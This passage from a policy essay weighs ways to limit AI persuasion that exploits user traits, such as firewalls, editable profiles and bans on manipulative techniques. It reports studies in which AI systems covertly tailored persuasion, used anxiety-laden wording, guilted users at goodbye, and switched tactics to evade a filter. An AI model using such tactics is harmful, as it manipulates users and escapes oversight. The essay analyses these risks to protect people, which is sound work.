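An AI that starts a conversation with no personal information soon gets some. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study exchanged seven turns with the model on average, and the unpersonalized versions could respond to whatever they wrote. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. Some of that gain may come from adapting to the person, although a conversation also has room for more facts. The 0.43 points therefore measure what stored information adds to a conversation, which is what a firewall around stored notes would remove. Traits inferred during the conversation could add more than that.

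The kind of information may matter too. A personality trait might reveal what frightens someone, which age and employment status don't, and models can act on it. *The Dark Patterns of Personalized Persuasion in Large Language Models* (Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Płudowski et al., 2024) tested 19 models that were told about a reader's personality and asked to change the reader's mind. Some models used more anxiety-related words when the reader was high in neuroticism, the opposite of emotional stability. The researchers measured only the wording, not whether it persuaded anyone.

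*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) points out that a persuader with personal information has more options than one without it. At worst, it can ignore the information. A null result therefore shows that one method failed to exploit the information, and a better method might succeed.

The closest test of persuasion using an inferred psychological state had only 24 participants. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), each participant wore a virtual-reality headset and held four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the model received the person's heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. While participants were unaware of this, they rated the model's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with the signals and 2.33 without them. Across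 all four conversations, opinions moved towards the model's position in 25 of 47 with the signals and 12 of 46 without.

This effect is much larger than any in the political study, but its cause is uncertain. The model received the signals and the instructions together, and Wei and colleagues did not check whether it inferred people's states correctly. The model also asked fewer questions when it had the signals, with a question mark in 68% of its replies compared with 92% otherwise. If the more assertive style persuaded people, it might work without any signals, and a firewall would not prevent it.

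An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. Hackenburg and colleagues would have found the same 0.43-point average effect if personalization had shifted 2% of participants by 21.5 points and had no effect on the rest. None of these experiments was designed to recruit vulnerable people, and Wei and colleagues deliberately avoided personal decisions about health, money and safety. The studies therefore give little reason to worry about the average user's political opinions, but they don't show how personalization would affect, for example, an anxious customer choosing medical cover.

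### What a firewall would leave in place

If Hackenburg and colleagues' averages applied to the insurance assistant, removing stored information would leave about 95% of its persuasive effect (8.34 of 8.77 points). This figure is only an illustration, since *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* (2026) rightly warns against applying effect sizes from political debates to health. But it shows how persuasive an assistant may be using arguments that work on almost anyone. The methods that made Hackenburg and colleagues' models more persuasive also made them less accurate, and a firewall would not correct their false claims.

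Separation also would not limit the effects of long-term use of an assistant. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationships with an AI on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier sessions, another had a summary of the person's answers to a long survey, and a third had neither. Whichever version participants used, it was mainly repeated use that changed how competent and useful they found the AI and how close they felt to it. Personalization did affect how willing they were to seek advice and share information.

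Persuasion also depends on how often an assistant gets a chance to persuade. In Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla's *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), 3,160 people used a chatbot, and many of them gave it a summary from their previous AI. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. This shifted their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted another group's by 0.36. Even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters, 40% of the first group never encountered the subject.

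That is reassuring for political topics that people seldom discuss, but less so for sales. A customer who asks whether medical cover is worth £40 has already raised the subject. When Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to present it favourably, attitudes shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

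People may object to covert tailoring even when it seldom changes their decisions, so there is still some reason for a firewall despite the weak average effect. A firewall would address complaints from two ChatGPT users whom Monteiro and colleagues interviewed. One found visible, ad-style recommendations less intrusive than an assistant that changes how it talks to them, which is "when it gets creepy". The other worried that advertisers could use a known weakness to design manipulative offers.

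### What a firewall would cost

The case for letting assistants adapt is strongest in teaching and health. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that training on average preferences serves an "average user" who may not exist. If 60% of the people who judge answers prefer direct ones and 40% prefer ones with caveats, a model that learns the average will be direct with everyone. A student meeting a concept for the first time needs a different explanation than an engineer fixing a fault does, and a patient with little medical knowledge needs different wording than a doctor does.

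Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% for personalized models on LaMP, a benchmark for personalized text. These scores don't measure whether students learn more or patients follow their treatment, so they are poor evidence of how much education and medicine would lose with a firewall. Some of the loss is also avoidable, because a tutor can ask what a student already knows and a patient can ask for plain language, as in the intent layer that Liu and colleagues propose. But beginners often can't tell what they have misunderstood, and someone who struggles to read may be embarrassed to say so.

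A firewall around all persuasive output would block even more useful output, because persuasion can help people. According to *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (2026), tailoring a message to someone's psychological traits can make it more effective, including when it encourages them to seek counselling, keep up therapy or question harmful beliefs about themselves. An assistant that knew a user was anxious could use that knowledge to explain why a first appointment is less daunting than it sounds. A ban on using traits in any message that could change a user's choice would block this explanation as well as the insurance pitch. The boundary therefore has to depend on the message's purpose, not just on whether it persuades.

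Gârbacea considers style, tone, level of detail and adjustment for expertise suitable for personalization. Emotionally charged situations and vulnerable people call for safeguards, and facts and safety information should be the same for everyone. These rules would keep personalization from changing the price and risk stated in the insurance answer, but the assistant could still exploit anxiety through its tone. They would work better if they also distinguished help the user asked for from attempts to sell something.

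The most serious drawback is lost protection. Children may not mention their age, and a person in crisis may show it only through a series of hopeless messages. A system barred from inferring age or distress has to wait for the user to disclose it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) cites earlier work in which a small share of companion-app users disclosed a mental health crisis and the chatbots often responded badly. Recognizing a crisis is therefore not enough, but an assistant that ignored the signs would do worse.

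Protective uses can also tolerate errors that would be unacceptable elsewhere. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 users are in crisis, and a detector recognizes 90 of them but also flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 1,089 people, of whom only about 8% are in crisis. If the system responds with a kind sentence and a helpline number, the 999 people flagged by mistake lose very little. If it locks their accounts or stores "suicidal" in their profiles, the same errors do real damage. An exception for emergencies should therefore limit what the system does with an estimate and how long it keeps it, and above all should keep the estimate away from the part of the system that sells.

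### The alternatives in the insurance example

The obvious alternatives to a firewall are to stop inferring traits, to let users edit their profiles, or to ban manipulative techniques. They protect different people, as the invented sales figures used earlier show, in which half of the customers are anxious and an alarming answer sells better only to them. The assistant uses whatever sells best under each rule. For the editable profile, suppose one anxious customer in ten deletes the note about worrying and the assistant has no other clue:

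| Rule | Who gets the alarming answer | Share of all customers | Average sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Anxious customers | 50% | 22.5% |
| Firewall, or no inference | Everyone | 100% | 20% |
| Editable profile | Anxious customers who kept the note | 45% | 21.75% |
| Ban on alarming sales pitches | Nobody | 0% | 15% |

With these numbers, a firewall doubles how many people the assistant frightens and does not protect the anxious ones. Only the ban on the technique protects everyone. This result depends on the seller's incentive and assumes that an inspector can recognize an alarming pitch.

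### Not inferring traits at all

A ban on inference would prevent harms that a firewall can't. If a company never concludes that a customer is anxious, it can't leak, sell or later reuse that conclusion, and it can't store a false one. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study often resisted conclusions that software drew from messages they had written for a particular task. One had pasted in a job description, and the software treated a detail from it as a fact about the participant. People who type something to get help with an email haven't necessarily agreed to have it used to draw conclusions about them.

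A company could obey a ban on storing inferred user traits, and an auditor could check its databases. A ban on inferring traits at all would be much harder to obey, because a model learns to infer them as it learns to predict text. Taken literally, that ban would also prevent the model from recognizing that a user is a child or in crisis. The storage ban is therefore more realistic, but it would still let the model respond to anxious wording in the current conversation.

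### Letting users see and edit the profile

People who can read their own profiles are well placed to spot mistakes in them. Monteiro and colleagues' participants rated 22 of the 215 inferences as both inaccurate and uncomfortable. They wanted to correct such inferences, keep others private or have them expire when a task was over, and see the messages behind each one. Their average comfort, on a five-point scale, was 3.75 for the AI company improving its conversations, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools acting on their behalf. A single switch for all personalization wouldn't let users make those distinctions.

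This remedy would preserve more of the benefits than a firewall. The student could correct a wrong estimate of what they know, and the anxious customer could let the assistant use the note for health questions but not for insurance. Chen and colleagues built a dashboard that displayed a model's estimates of its users, which suggests a company could show some of what the model infers during a conversation as well as what it stores.

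This helps only if people look at the profile, and few may do so. Tang and colleagues put a "Sponsored" link on answers that contained ads. The link opened an explanation that could include the user's profile. Of the 58 people who had this link, no more than four clicked it, and about half said they hadn't noticed it. More people tried to change their ad settings by asking the chatbot, so a profile that users could question in ordinary conversation might work better.

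Knowing about a profile may not protect people from its use either. Wei and colleagues told participants about the sensing before the third conversation. After that, the signals raised persuasiveness ratings by 0.33 points instead of 1.42, but there was no clear evidence that the signals had less effect on people's opinions. The study was too small to rule out a difference, and the later conversations may have differed for other reasons, such as tiredness. Still, a customer could read "worries about health" in their profile, agree that it is true and be just as frightened by the next sales pitch.

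### Restricting techniques whoever the target is

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) propose regulating how an AI persuades. They distinguish rational persuasion, which gives people relevant facts and sound reasons, from manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information in ways that weaken people's ability to decide for themselves. They argue that manipulation does harm even when the resulting choice turns out well, and that people can agree on this more easily than on which choices are bad for whom.

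They see "little inherent process harm" in personalization. Giving someone with a history of burnout good reasons to take a break is both personalized and rational. Personalization becomes dangerous when it makes a manipulative technique more effective, and their example is fearmongering aimed at a person prone to anxiety. On this view, a rule should forbid the fearmongering but allow the burnout advice.

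Research on companion apps supports this approach because it shows that techniques can work without knowledge of the target's weaknesses. De Freitas and colleagues sent 1,200 simulated farewells to six popular apps, and 43% of the replies used tactics such as guilt or hints that the user would miss something. In experiments with 3,300 US adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger explained the effect better than enjoyment did. A firewall that hid every user's loneliness from the app would not stop it from making them feel guilty for leaving, but a ban on using guilt when users say goodbye would protect them all.

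Such a ban also doesn't require the company to build a trait detector. An inspector can compare a reply with a list of forbidden tactics, and El-Sayed and colleagues suggest training classifiers to do this automatically. But a system can adapt to such a filter by switching to a tactic the filter misses, as Williams and colleagues' booking model did.

The insurance answer is a harder case than a guilty goodbye because the story of the stranded patient may be true and relevant. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking and stimulating negative emotions among the features that can make an AI manipulative, but a useful warning may also have to select facts and cause some fear. Whether the story counts as manipulation could depend on how anxious its reader is. If so, the inspector would need the estimate that the rule was supposed to make unnecessary. A simpler rule would require every sales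 answer that mentions a rare disaster to include how rare it is, whoever the reader is.

Even that rule would let the assistant choose among honest arguments. It could tell the anxious customer about the medical limit and the calm one about lost luggage, giving both accurate odds. El-Sayed and colleagues might regard this as rational persuasion tailored to its audience. A firewall would still be useful to anyone who objects to a seller choosing even honest arguments by the customer's temperament.
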